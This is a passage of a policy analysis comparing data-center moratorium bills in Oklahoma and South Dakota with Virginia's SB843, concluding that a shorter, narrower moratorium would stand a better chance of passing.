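Oklahoma's SB1488 proposed a pause closer in length to the one in Perry's bill. Republican senator Kendal Sacchieri wanted it to last until November 1, 2029, while the state's utility regulator studied water supplies, electricity rates, property values and the best locations for data centers, according to the Oklahoma Senate's *Senator Sacchieri Files Legislation to Address Unknown Impacts of Data Centers*. MultiState lists a 100 MW threshold, so smaller projects could have continued. The bill missed key legislative deadlines and was unlikely to advance.

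Even a short moratorium limited to the largest data centers can fail early. South Dakota's SB232 would have stopped their construction and expansion through June 30, 2027. The Pitch reports that the Senate State Affairs Committee tabled the bill after it failed to pass.

These states differ too much from Virginia to base a numerical estimate of SB843's chances on them. But none of the measures described here became law in a form as broad as Perry's bill. Her best chance of passing a moratorium is probably to propose one shorter than three years, with a size threshold, an exemption for buildings under construction and a deadline for the state's plan.
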